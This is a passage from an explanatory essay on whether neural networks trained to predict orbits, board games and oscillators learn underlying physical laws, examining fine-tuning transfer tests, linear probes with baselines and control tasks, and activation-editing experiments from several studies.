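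The network still failed. The search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance, but by a factor of about 8,000 between 1 and 10 AU instead of 100. The hidden masses therefore probably account for only part of the original failure.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Mass can't explain poor results on the frog task, because the frog's calls determine its pad exactly. The team trained five types of network on rows of two to five pads. With five pads, the next call that each network rated most likely was always a possible one. On the probe, the networks did well with few pads and worse as the number grew. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, the lowest of the five types on both. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

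This may be because an LSTM has to carry forward a summary of the calls, and the current pad is a natural one to keep. A transformer can use the whole sequence at every step, so it can wait to work out the pad until a prediction depends on it. It may therefore not have the pad already stored for a new task to use.

The other game was Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. The networks trained on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares the players chose. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it.

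To find out what the networks were tracking instead, the team fine-tuned one to output the whole board. Many of its boards contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The team then split the score for distinguishing states by whether the boards being compared allow the same moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on different boards that allow different moves, but only 0.46 on different boards that allow the same moves. All five types of network showed this gap, in the lily pad task as well as in Othello. The networks tended to group together situations that allow the same next moves.

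One would expect this from networks that learned by predicting the next move. The orbit network learned by predicting the next position, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so it would likely group together planets that differ only in mass.

A network can learn about the board from training and still score low on the probe. A transformer with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same Othello tasks, so by this measure training on 20 million games made the transformer no better at respecting state and much worse at distinguishing it. Yet when Vafa and colleagues had both versions learn which colour has more discs on the board, the one trained on the games reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. They report that networks with better probe scores generally did better on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but this comparison is an exception.

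### The objection that fine-tuning does the damage

Fine-tuning changes the network that it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit network did contain the relevant physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. Their alternative leaves the weights alone. They run the network on an orbit, record the 768 activations h at one of its later layers, and fit a linear probe, which is a formula of the form

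s = Wh + b,

where s is the physical quantity they are looking for. The same W and b have to work for all orbits and all times, so the probe has little room to do the physics itself.

They repeated the orbit experiment and tested several methods of predicting the force vector on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
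| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The probe on the unchanged network mostly did well on the planets of the Solar System, although its correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. After full fine-tuning, the correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, meaning the predicted force pointed away from the Sun.

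The team then found that fine-tuning had shifted the weights in the later layers by about 10%, and that the activations there no longer resembled the original ones. Among the units whose weights had changed most, the strongest correlations with the planet's speed and distance had dropped by about 0.15, while those with mass had not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of exactly one solar mass, so the network could reduce its errors with shortcuts that work only at that mass.

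They also give a theoretical argument for the linear probe. Suppose a network predicts the next position by adding an update to the current one. If it predicts well, the update is close to the true change in position, so the activations must contain that change. A small change in position changes any smooth physical quantity by an approximately proportional amount, which a linear formula can capture. This leads to a bound on the probe's error,

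error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term for the length of the time step,

where ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the positions, and K measures how much the factor of proportionality varies from place to place. In an orbit, it varies a great deal. The strength of gravity increases toward the star, and that direction turns through a full circle on every lap. The bound therefore guarantees little for planets, and the case for the probe there rests on the experiment.

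Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Four networks trained to simulate a supernova predicted it badly, and a linear probe could barely recover the gas's internal energy from their activations (correlations of about 0.2 at best). After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. The fine-tuned network had evidently learned the answer from the new examples, so the higher correlation is not evidence of what the original training taught it.

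In a simulation of turbulent gas, by contrast, the two methods gave similar correlations, 0.83 for the probe and 0.81 for fine-tuning. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. This match is less impressive because pressure was one of the network's inputs.

### What Vafa and colleagues can reply

The repeat of the orbit experiment used a higher learning rate than the original, so each step of fine-tuning made larger adjustments to the weights. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001. Vafa and colleagues used 0.0002 for the force vectors, after trying values up to 0.0005 and keeping the one with the smallest error on validation data. Larger adjustments disturb a network more, so fine-tuning may have done less damage in the original experiment.

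The complaint about narrow data applies to the Solar System, which has only one star, but not to the simulations used for the five formulas, which covered 9,000 systems with stars from half to five times the Sun's mass. The formula that Internò and colleagues present as the product of fine-tuning is the same as the one from sample 1, so a lack of variety in the stars can't explain it.

The unchanged network did not yield Newton's law either. The best formula from the linear probe is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, and the inverse-square part shrinks from 0.1 at r = 1 to 0.001 at r = 10, where the sine term can easily be much larger. In another formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. The correlation of 0.91 suggests that the activations contain a good approximation to the force vector, but much of that correlation could come from getting the direction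 right. The comparison also lacks a linear probe on an untrained network, which would show how much of the result is due to training on orbits.

The more fundamental reply is that a network can contain a quantity without being able to use it for new tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found this in an experiment without fine-tuning. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a hidden grid and gave language models a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring cells. As the list grew, the models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout. The team then added a few examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the word two cells below it, and tested the models on a new word.

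Four openly available models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, mostly failed, and were right only about 40% of the time even on a 4×4 grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the coordinates of each word, so those models could learn the rule. The grid was also less clear in the activations for the words in the examples than in those for the words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. Damage from fine-tuning can't explain the failure, because the weights never changed.

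This supports the way Vafa and colleagues frame their question. They study foundation models, which people train on broad data and then adapt to other tasks, and a law that disappears during adaptation is of little use for that purpose. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found that what a network contains does matter for adaptation, at least on Rubik's Cubes. The more accurately a probe could read the cube's state from a transformer's activations, the more the transformer gained from later reinforcement learning. But whether the orbit network had an implicit model of gravity before fine-tuning is a different question, and there the objection still applies.

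### What a failed transfer leaves possible

A failed transfer test shows that the network, adapted by this method with this many examples, does not generalise as Newton's law does. Near-perfect orbit predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model can readily apply the law to new tasks. The network may still encode the planet's speed and distance and use them to predict orbits, and a different method of adaptation might make them usable in other tasks.

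The choice of the new task can matter as much as the method. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities. The transformer received only code numbers for the cities, but a map of the world formed in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and introduced them by fine-tuning, mainly with examples of a single task. When that task was about angles, the transformer could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but when it was about distances, the transformer could use them only for distances. If a new city fails to fit in, Park suspects either that the map is fractured or that fine-tuning's adjustments don't reach the right part of it, and a single failed transfer isn't enough to determine which.

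The orbit network could have learned Kepler's description of the planets instead of Newton's. For a single planet, the two contain the same information. The shape, size and orientation of the ellipse, the period and the planet's place on the ellipse together determine its position, its velocity and the mass of its star, and vice versa. Two situations that match in one description therefore also match in the other. But the two descriptions make different tasks easy. A weighted sum of positions and velocities is simple in Newton's variables and complicated in Kepler's, so a network that had learned Kepler's description could still do badly on the 100 tasks.

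A more informative experiment would use the planet's acceleration as the target, because it can be calculated from the path without knowing the planet's mass. It would give the oracle only information that can be obtained from the path, and it would fine-tune an untrained network in the same way for comparison. If the trained network needed far fewer examples than the untrained one and generalised in the same ways as the oracle, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than how to continue an ellipse.

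## Reading physical quantities from a network's activations

Internò and colleagues fit a linear probe to the orbit network's activations without changing the network's weights, and the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. How much such a correlation shows about the network depends on how researchers fit the probe and what it would have scored if the network had learned nothing.

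### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose someone wants to know whether a network that predicts planetary positions carries the planet's distance from the sun. Fitting a probe takes three steps:

1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on many simulated orbits. At each moment i, record the activations hᵢ of one layer and the true distance sᵢ, which the simulation supplies.
2. Find the multipliers w and the constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(sᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)².
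3. Apply the same w and b to orbits that played no part in the fit, and compare the predictions ŝᵢ with the true distances.

The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the average distance. A probe that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Scores near 1 look more alike than they are. The typical error, as a share of the quantity's standard deviation, is √(1 − R²), which comes to 37% at an R² of 0.86, 32% at 0.9 and 3% at 0.999.

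Correlation is a less strict measure because it ignores scale. For Uranus, the force probe that Internò and colleagues fitted had a correlation of about 0.8 but an average error of about 70%, so it tracked changes in the force but got its size wrong.

How well a probe recovers the force also depends on the layer. In the early layers of the orbit network, a small neural network probe recovered the force better than a linear probe did. The linear probe improved with depth and did best at the tenth block of layers. The early layers evidently contained the information needed to compute the force, but the probe had to do some of the computing itself.

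### What a probe would score anyway

The launcher network shows how easily a probe can succeed. Its task doesn't involve flight time, but for targets between 10 and 35 metres away, the flight time 2v sin(θ)/g is almost linear in the angle the network outputs. A linear probe given only that output would recover the flight time with an R² above 0.999, and one given only the network's input would score about 0.997.

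So a probe's score should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a probe on the raw input, which gave a correlation of 0.45 for the orbit network's force. A stricter one is a probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. Such a network mixes its inputs in hundreds of arbitrary ways, and a probe can often pick out a useful mixture.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. Accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. When the layers that combine words with their context had random weights, accuracy was still 96.3%.

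Shuffled labels guard against a different problem, which is that a probe reading 768 activations can fit a lot of noise. If it is trained on only 1,000 examples with the true distances shuffled among them, it will still reach an R² of about 0.77 on those examples, but about zero or worse on new ones. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffling ten times and reports the share of the shuffled probe's error that the real probe removes.

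Shuffling destroys every regularity in the labels, however, so it can't detect a probe that memorises something real but irrelevant. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such a task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. On the real task, a linear probe got 97.2% right and a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3%. On the control task, they got 71.2% and 92.8%. The difference between real and control accuracy, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more flexible probe could have reached nearly all of its accuracy on the real task by memorising.

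The probe on ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate than the one on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, so it relied less on word identity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control-task method's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations contain the word's identity, so a good score on the control task partly reflects the network. The study's own type of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is probably best treated as a warning that the probe could have learned the task itself, not as proof that it did.

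For orbits, the counterpart of a word is a whole solar system. A researcher could assign each system a random number and check whether a probe recovers it at later moments of the same orbits. If it can, a high score for the star's mass means little unless the test uses new systems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control. It shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might have used position as a shortcut. A researcher could likewise shuffle the stars' masses among planets at equal distances to test whether a mass probe relies only on distance. A probe that did would score just as well on the shuffled masses.

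### The orbit network's map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and three colleagues used linear probes to investigate why the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained had failed to apply Newton's law. They started with the 7,000 bins that stand for the values of each coordinate. The network represents each bin by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that start out random and change during training.

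The team fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from the finished network's embeddings. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. Random embeddings would reach about 0.11 if the probe were scored on the same 7,000 bins it was fitted to, so training produced most of this spatial map. But the map is coarse. The bins span 100 astronomical units, and an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When the team plotted a circular orbit using the probe's predicted positions, it appeared as four blurred clouds, one in each quadrant.

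The paper goes too far in calling the poor map a deal breaker on the grounds that a network that cannot work out distances cannot work out gravity. The network's predictions of the next position were far more accurate than 11 astronomical units, so it must distinguish neighbouring bins somewhere. The embeddings are only its first step, and it could hold fine detail in a nonlinear form, as the team acknowledges. The probe does show that the network had to learn to recover something as basic as which places are close together.

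To see what a good map requires, the team trained small transformers on a point swinging back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall of the probe's score from 1 followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Ten times as many bins therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but blur the positions, so an intermediate number works best. Lengthening the embeddings beyond about eight numbers hardly helped.

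The network can instead take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu's team traced this to errors that build up when the network predicts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so a slightly wrong position leads to a worse one, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. With bins, a small error often disappears when the network rounds to the nearest bin.

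To fix this, the team added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target. This trains the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. The networks were then tested by giving them 50 positions of an orbit and having them generate the next 50. With the best amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates did better than the best networks using bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than networks using bins when there was plenty of training data, which may explain the earlier result.

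### Two past positions or a hundred

A better map didn't determine which physics the network would learn, so the team varied the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Their simulated planets all orbited the same fixed sun, in units where GM = 1. The orbits had average radii from 0.5 to 2 and ranged from circles to ellipses with an eccentricity of 0.8. The simulation recorded 100 positions of each planet at time intervals of 0.2.

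The team looked for the gravitational force, both its magnitude and its two components, and for quantities that describe the elliptical orbit. These were the semi-major axis, the semi-minor axis, and a vector that points toward the planet's closest approach and whose length grows with the eccentricity. The team fitted linear probes at many places inside each network and kept the best score for each quantity.

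| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer contexts gave steadily better scores for the ellipse and worse ones for the force. The team concluded that networks with short contexts learn a Newtonian model, which calculates the force and takes one step, and that networks with long contexts learn a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve. Networks with longer contexts also made better predictions far into the future.

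Changing one setting produces these large, orderly differences. But both networks contain both groups of quantities to some degree, because the force on each planet depends only on its position, and two positions are enough to determine the ellipse when the sun never changes. The networks differ in how readily a linear formula can extract these quantities.

### How much force comes free

A network that predicts well from two positions could make the force easy to read for a reason that has little to do with what it has learned. If no force acted, the planet would simply repeat its last step. Gravity adds a small correction, so for a short time step Δt

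next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + a Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. Turned around, this gives

a ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / Δt².

The network receives the previous and current positions and predicts the next one. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a late layer can easily contain all three positions. A linear probe can then compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, just by combining them with the weights 1, −2 and 1.

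The test result does not depend on how the network computes the next position. A lookup table that stored a next position for every pair of past positions would also pass. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) calls a quantity "output-entangled" if it is approximately a linear function of the network's output, and treats such quantities separately because tests on them are hard to interpret. Acceleration is output-entangled once the two past positions are given.

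The probe can recover the force from the predicted next position only if that prediction is very accurate, because dividing by Δt², here 0.04, multiplies every error in the position by 25. For a planet at distance 1, an R² of 0.999 requires the next position to be right to within about 0.001.

The formula also assumes that the acceleration hardly changes during a step, and this assumption fails near the sun. The table shows the results of applying the formula to exact positions at a planet's closest approach, for orbits in the range Liu's team simulated.

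| Orbit | Distance from the sun | True acceleration | Two-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of radius 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| Average radius 1, eccentricity 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| Average radius 0.6, eccentricity 0.7 | 0.18 | 30.9 | 14.6 |
| Average radius 0.5, eccentricity 0.8 | 0.10 | 100 | 19.4 |

The estimate is off by a third of one percent for the circle and is too small by a factor of five in the last row. It is a weighted average of the acceleration over the step before and the step after, during which the innermost planet moves about 270° around the sun.

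Because R² adds up squared errors, these close passages, where the forces are by far the largest, dominate the score. On the full range of orbits, the two-point estimate would fall well short of 0.999. The activations of the network given two positions must therefore have provided the probe with better information than the three positions alone. This supports the team's case, and the arithmetic argument cannot explain the whole result.

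Arithmetic on the positions may still explain much of the probe's success. Away from the sun, it gives the force almost perfectly. Close to the sun, the next position depends steeply on distance, so the network needs activations that rise steeply as the distance shrinks, and a probe can include these in its linear combination. An accurate predictor would need such activations whether it computed a force or interpolated between remembered cases. Fitting one probe directly to the previous, current and true next positions, and another to an untrained network, would help show how much the network had learned. A linear formula using only the current position would score below 0.1, so the force is not trivially present in the input.

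If every accurate two-point predictor has to encode the acceleration, then a network that learns to predict from two positions has learned the acceleration at every position in its training data. For those orbits, the acceleration matches Newton's law, and a defender of the Newtonian reading could take this as proof of their view. But the remembered table would match Newton's law there too, so the argument shows only that the network matches it on the trained range.

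### Whether fitting ellipses is a failure

*From Kepler to Newton* treats the long-context network as a curve-fitter that has missed the mechanism, which is hard to defend on this task because following the ellipse is a way of solving Newton's equation for a single planet. For long forecasts, it is the better way. An astronomer predicting a planet's position in ten years would also use the ellipse rather than add up thousands of small steps, each with its own error. A hundred past positions also average out noise that would badly distort an estimate from two, which is how the team explains the long-context network's more accurate forecasts.

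An ellipse is a poor substitute for the force law when the task changes. Two heavy planets that attract each other deviate from their ellipses, while the inverse-square law still holds for each pair of bodies. The team speculates that only a network with the mechanism could handle situations far outside its training. That seems likely for a network that computes forces between any bodies at any distance, but the probes cannot show that the short-context network does this, because its data included only one planet and one sun.

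In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu takes a milder view. He writes that world models are not unique and that several may do equally well when a network has a single task. He suggests making a network prefer Newton's law by training it on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where it can no longer predict the motion by continuing a curve.

The data may also fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives a clear example. One object moves under an inverse-square attraction, and another under a pull that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring. With suitable units, both can travel the same circle at the same speed forever, so no learning method can distinguish the laws from a recording of that motion, however long and precise. Releasing each object from rest at twice the radius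 would distinguish them immediately, because the initial acceleration would be ¼ under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring-like law.

The orbits that Liu's team used don't have this defect. Many are elongated, with the sun at one focus, whereas the spring-like pull would put it at the centre of the ellipse. The data were therefore enough to distinguish these laws at distances from 0.1 to 3.6. The long-context network used ellipses because they were useful for prediction, not because the data lacked evidence.

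But the sun's mass was the same throughout the data, which limits what the short-context network could have learned. If the sun were twice as heavy, the planet's path would curve more sharply, but the network would go on applying the old force, because it takes a third past position to see how far the path bends. Restricting the context to two positions therefore brings out the force only because every example has the same sun. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars had different masses, so the same restriction would have made accurate prediction impossible.

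### The right information in other variables

Physicists already had names for the force and the ellipse, but a network may represent neither. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) built a network with only a few variables, which made them easy to inspect.

The network has three parts. An encoder turns the starting conditions into a short list of internal variables h. A second network, f, gives their rate of change, dh/dt = f(h, r₀), and a standard numerical method uses f to compute their values at later times. A decoder turns the variables at each moment into a prediction of what an observer would see. The design assumes that some differential equation governs the variables, but it doesn't specify the variables or the equation.

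For gravity, the team simulated 1,000 paths of a light body around a heavy one. The starting distance r₀ varied from 1 to 3, in units where r₀ = 1 gives a circle, larger values up to 2 give ellipses, and values above 2 give open paths. The network received r₀ and had to output the distance r at 100 moments. It did badly with one internal variable and well with two, and adding more helped little. Two is the right number because the body's distance and radial speed dr/dt, together with r₀, determine how the distance changes next.

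Neither variable was the distance, however, and neither was the speed. Each was a mixture of both:

h₁ = a₁ r + b₁ dr/dt + c₁,
h₂ = a₂ r + b₂ dr/dt + c₂.

This description fitted the internal variables with an error of about 1%. The rates of change that f had learned matched the same mixtures of speed and acceleration, calculated from Newton's law, to within about 3%. Only r₀ varied between the paths, so all the possible states at any one moment lay along a single curve. This made a good fit easier to achieve than it would be for bodies with every combination of distance and speed.

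Both distance and speed can be recovered exactly from the mixtures. Suppose h₁ is r + 2 dr/dt and h₂ is r − dr/dt. Then (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 is the distance and (h₁ − h₂)/3 is the speed. A researcher looking for a single variable that follows distance alone would find none, but a linear probe could recover the distance because it computes a weighted sum of the variables.

Li, Gu and Wu also separated the mixtures by requiring the second variable to be the rate of change of the first, as in any second-order equation such as Newton's. The network then learned distance and radial speed as separate variables, though their scales and zero points could differ from the physical ones. Training on prediction alone had not favored this pair over any pair of mixtures. The same requirement failed to separate the four variables in a harder quantum-mechanical example.

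A linear probe can recover a quantity from linear mixtures, but not after every change of variables. For example, it could miss g in the launcher that stores v²/g and v/g. A more flexible probe would recover g, but it could also compute more of the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations, an effect that Hewitt and Liang measured. A low score from a linear probe therefore shows only that the quantity is not linearly available at that layer.

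### Present but unused

A high decoding score does not show that the network uses the quantity. For example, flight time can be decoded almost perfectly from the launcher's activations, even though the launcher does not need it.

Liao and Cao studied less artificial cases. One of their networks predicts a pendulum's next state from its current angle and speed. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00. But the network didn't need the energy to make its prediction, since the angle and speed were enough, and the prediction hardly changed when Liao and Cao altered the activations along the direction the probe had found. Probes also don't always recover energy. In a network that predicted waves, the R² for energy was only 0.13, but it rose to 0.99 when they trained a network on a task that depended on the energy.

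Training a network so that a physical quantity can be read from its activations does not guarantee that its predictions will use that quantity. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict planetary orbits and, from the same activations, physical quantities such as force or angular momentum. Training on angular momentum improved the predicted orbits, even though the network did not use its angular momentum output to generate them. In general, however, a better readout of a physical quantity did not necessarily make long predictions more reliable.

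Probe scores can also fail to distinguish networks that work outside their training conditions from those that don't. Liao and Cao compared twelve networks on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. A linear probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Outside their training conditions, six of the networks still answered correctly, while the six that relied on the shortcut were right only 14% of the time.

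## Changing activations to test whether a quantity is used

To test whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read from its activations, researchers edit the activations to change that quantity and check whether the output changes as the physical law requires.

### Overwriting one quantity

Suppose a network receives a ball's launch speed and angle, along with measurements of a weight falling under the local gravity, and predicts where the ball will be after one second. Its training covered many strengths of gravity. A researcher who wants to know whether it uses g can take four steps:

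1. Fit a linear probe for g to the activations h of one layer. The probe's multipliers, scaled to length 1, define a direction û, and û·h measures how far a set of activations extends along it.
2. Run the network on a case s, say a throw at 20 metres per second and 23.7° on Earth, and on a donor case s′, say a slower and steeper throw on the Moon.
3. Run s again, stop at the chosen layer and replace its activations with h(s) + û (û·h(s′) − û·h(s)).
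4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and compare the output with what the law gives for the new value of g.

For example, with only two activations and û = (0.6, 0.8), Earth activations of (5, 9) have a component of 10.2 along û, and Moon activations of (4, 1) have a component of 3.2. The formula changes the Earth activations to (0.8, 3.4), which lowers their component along û to 3.2 and leaves their component perpendicular to û unchanged.

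Before the edit, the network should place the ball 18.3 metres out and 3.1 metres up. If the network uses g as the law does, the edit should raise the height to 7.2 metres and leave the horizontal distance unchanged. If the distance changes too, the direction probably encodes something besides gravity, such as part of the donor's lower speed. Any large enough disturbance will change the output, so researchers also try random directions for comparison.

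The best-known early use of such edits on a world model is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves and fitted probes that recovered the board from its activations. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 wrong moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, it averaged 0.06 compared with 2.59, which is hard to explain by memorised games. Their probe was itself a small neural network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler representation, in which the network encodes discs as "mine"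 or "yours" instead of black or white. Adding a vector at each layer then flipped a disc just as effectively, with an average of 0.10 errors. Late in the game, though, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so it seems to have a second way of finding them. A similar network scored poorly on Vafa and colleagues' transfer test, so a network can use a board representation for the task it was trained on without applying it to new tasks.

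### How transformers predict a spring

*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) applied this approach to a weight bouncing on a spring. The weight's acceleration is −ω₀²x, where x is its distance from the resting point and ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates. A pendulum making small swings obeys the same equation with ω₀² = g/L, so its frequency depends on its length L and gravitational acceleration g.

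The team trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position x and velocity v from the earlier ones. The frequency and the time step Δt differed from one sequence to the next, so each network had to infer what it needed from the earlier points. The team wanted to know which numerical method the networks had learned, and considered three candidates. All of them use the matrix A that turns position and velocity into their rates of change:

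- The linear multistep method combines rates of change at several past points and needs AΔt.
- The Taylor method starts from the latest point and adds successive corrections, which need powers of AΔt.
- The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest point by e^(AΔt), which gives the exact answer:

x_next = cos(ω₀Δt) x + (sin(ω₀Δt)/ω₀) v
v_next = −ω₀ sin(ω₀Δt) x + cos(ω₀Δt) v.

If a network uses one of these methods, its activations should contain the matrix the method needs. Networks that represent the matrix better should predict better. The matrix should account for most of the variation in some layer's activations, and changing it should change the output predictably.

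| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the matrix from the activations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between that R² and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in the activations that the matrix explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the edit | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the edit in the last row, the team predicted a layer's activations from the matrix alone and replaced the real activations with the prediction, which discarded everything else at that point. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always answering with the average. That is a weak test, but the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two matrices. The team also inserted matrices calculated for a different time step or frequency, and the networks' predictions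 matched the altered system best when the inserted matrix was the exponential.

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential method. However, the other two methods are accurate only for short time steps, and the steps in the data ranged up to a full oscillation. After half an oscillation, a weight released from rest is at −1 times its starting position, but the Taylor method with three corrections gives −3.9 times. No network that predicted well could have relied on that method throughout. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about which method a network would use if several worked.

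The study provides good evidence that a network can infer numbers describing the dynamics from a few observations, hold them in its activations and use them to predict. This is close to having the same causal structure as the law. But the matrix mixes the frequency with the time step. In a network trained on pendulums, the corresponding numbers would mix g with both the pendulum's length and the time step.

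In a warm-up task, the networks saw pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w for each sequence, and had to predict the next y. An edit meant to set w to 0.5 worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and failed completely in 16. One possible reason is that the task can be solved without calculating w. For example, suppose a spring pulls with 6 newtons when stretched by 2 centimetres, and we want to know the force at 4 centimetres. We can calculate the stiffness, 3 newtons per centimetre, and multiply it by 4, or we can notice that the stretch has doubled and double the force. The second method always gives the right answer without calculating the constant in the law. This is a problem for the target-hitting argument, which assumes that a reliably correct system must hold that constant or something that serves the same function.

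When friction slows the weight, the evidence is much weaker. The best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three matrices together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Yet networks trained only on springs that oscillate before coming to rest also accurately predicted the motion of springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. The same equation of motion governs both cases, but its solutions involve sines and cosines in the first and only exponentials in the second. Nobody has identified the internal quantities behind these predictions, though the team suspects the networks use a numerical method that wasn't among its candidates.

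### Energy in pendulums, orbits and fluids

A network can also contain the steps of a textbook method but reach the answer another way. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes transformers that learned to give a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base, such as the hundreds digit of 4,731. The usual method for this example is to divide by 100, drop the remainder and take the last digit of the quotient. The paper found quantities resembling such quotients in the activations, but interventions showed that the output depended on earlier information about which digit the question asked for, not on the quotients.

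Liao and Cao looked for the same gap in networks that predict physical systems. They overwrite a quantity φ with a donor's value in many cases. For each case they record the difference Δφ between the donor's value and the original, and the resulting change Δy in the output. The score is the correlation between the two,

τ = corr(Δy, Δφ).

A value near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and a value near 0 means the edit has no consistent effect.

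| Network | Quantity | R² of the probe | τ for the network's own prediction | τ for an added readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Planet | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Planet | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Fluid (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

In every row, a probe recovered the quantity well, but overwriting it had almost no consistent effect on the predicted next state. The result isn't limited to tiny networks, since Poseidon-B, a foundation model for fluid flow, has 158 million weights.

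The last column is much less informative. For it, Liao and Cao froze the network and trained a small readout to turn its activations into the quantity itself or something equivalent, which for the pendulum was the highest angle of the swing. They take the high values of τ to mean that the network starts using its information once the training objective rewards it. But only the readout learned anything new. A readout trained to output energy has to depend on the activations that encode energy, so overwriting them is bound to change its output, whether or not the network itself used energy. The size of τ also depends heavily on the estimation method. For the pendulum, a more conservative method gave 0.17 instead of 0.97.

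### Why a τ near zero can mislead

The column for the network's own prediction is better evidence, but the network may store a quantity in several places. If an edit changes only one of them, the others can still supply the original value. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues edited each layer in turn through the last, because later layers also use activations that a single-layer edit leaves unchanged. Liao and Cao found that the rest of the network undid between 76% and almost all of an edit's effect within one step. When they widened a pendulum network from 16 to 64 units, τ for energy fell from 0.70 to 0.19 even though a probe could read the energy equally well. They therefore treat their high values of τ as lower bounds, and the low values need the same caution. But for the pendulum, they also overwrote 5 and 16 directions at once and still found no effect, which makes copies stored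 elsewhere a less likely explanation there.

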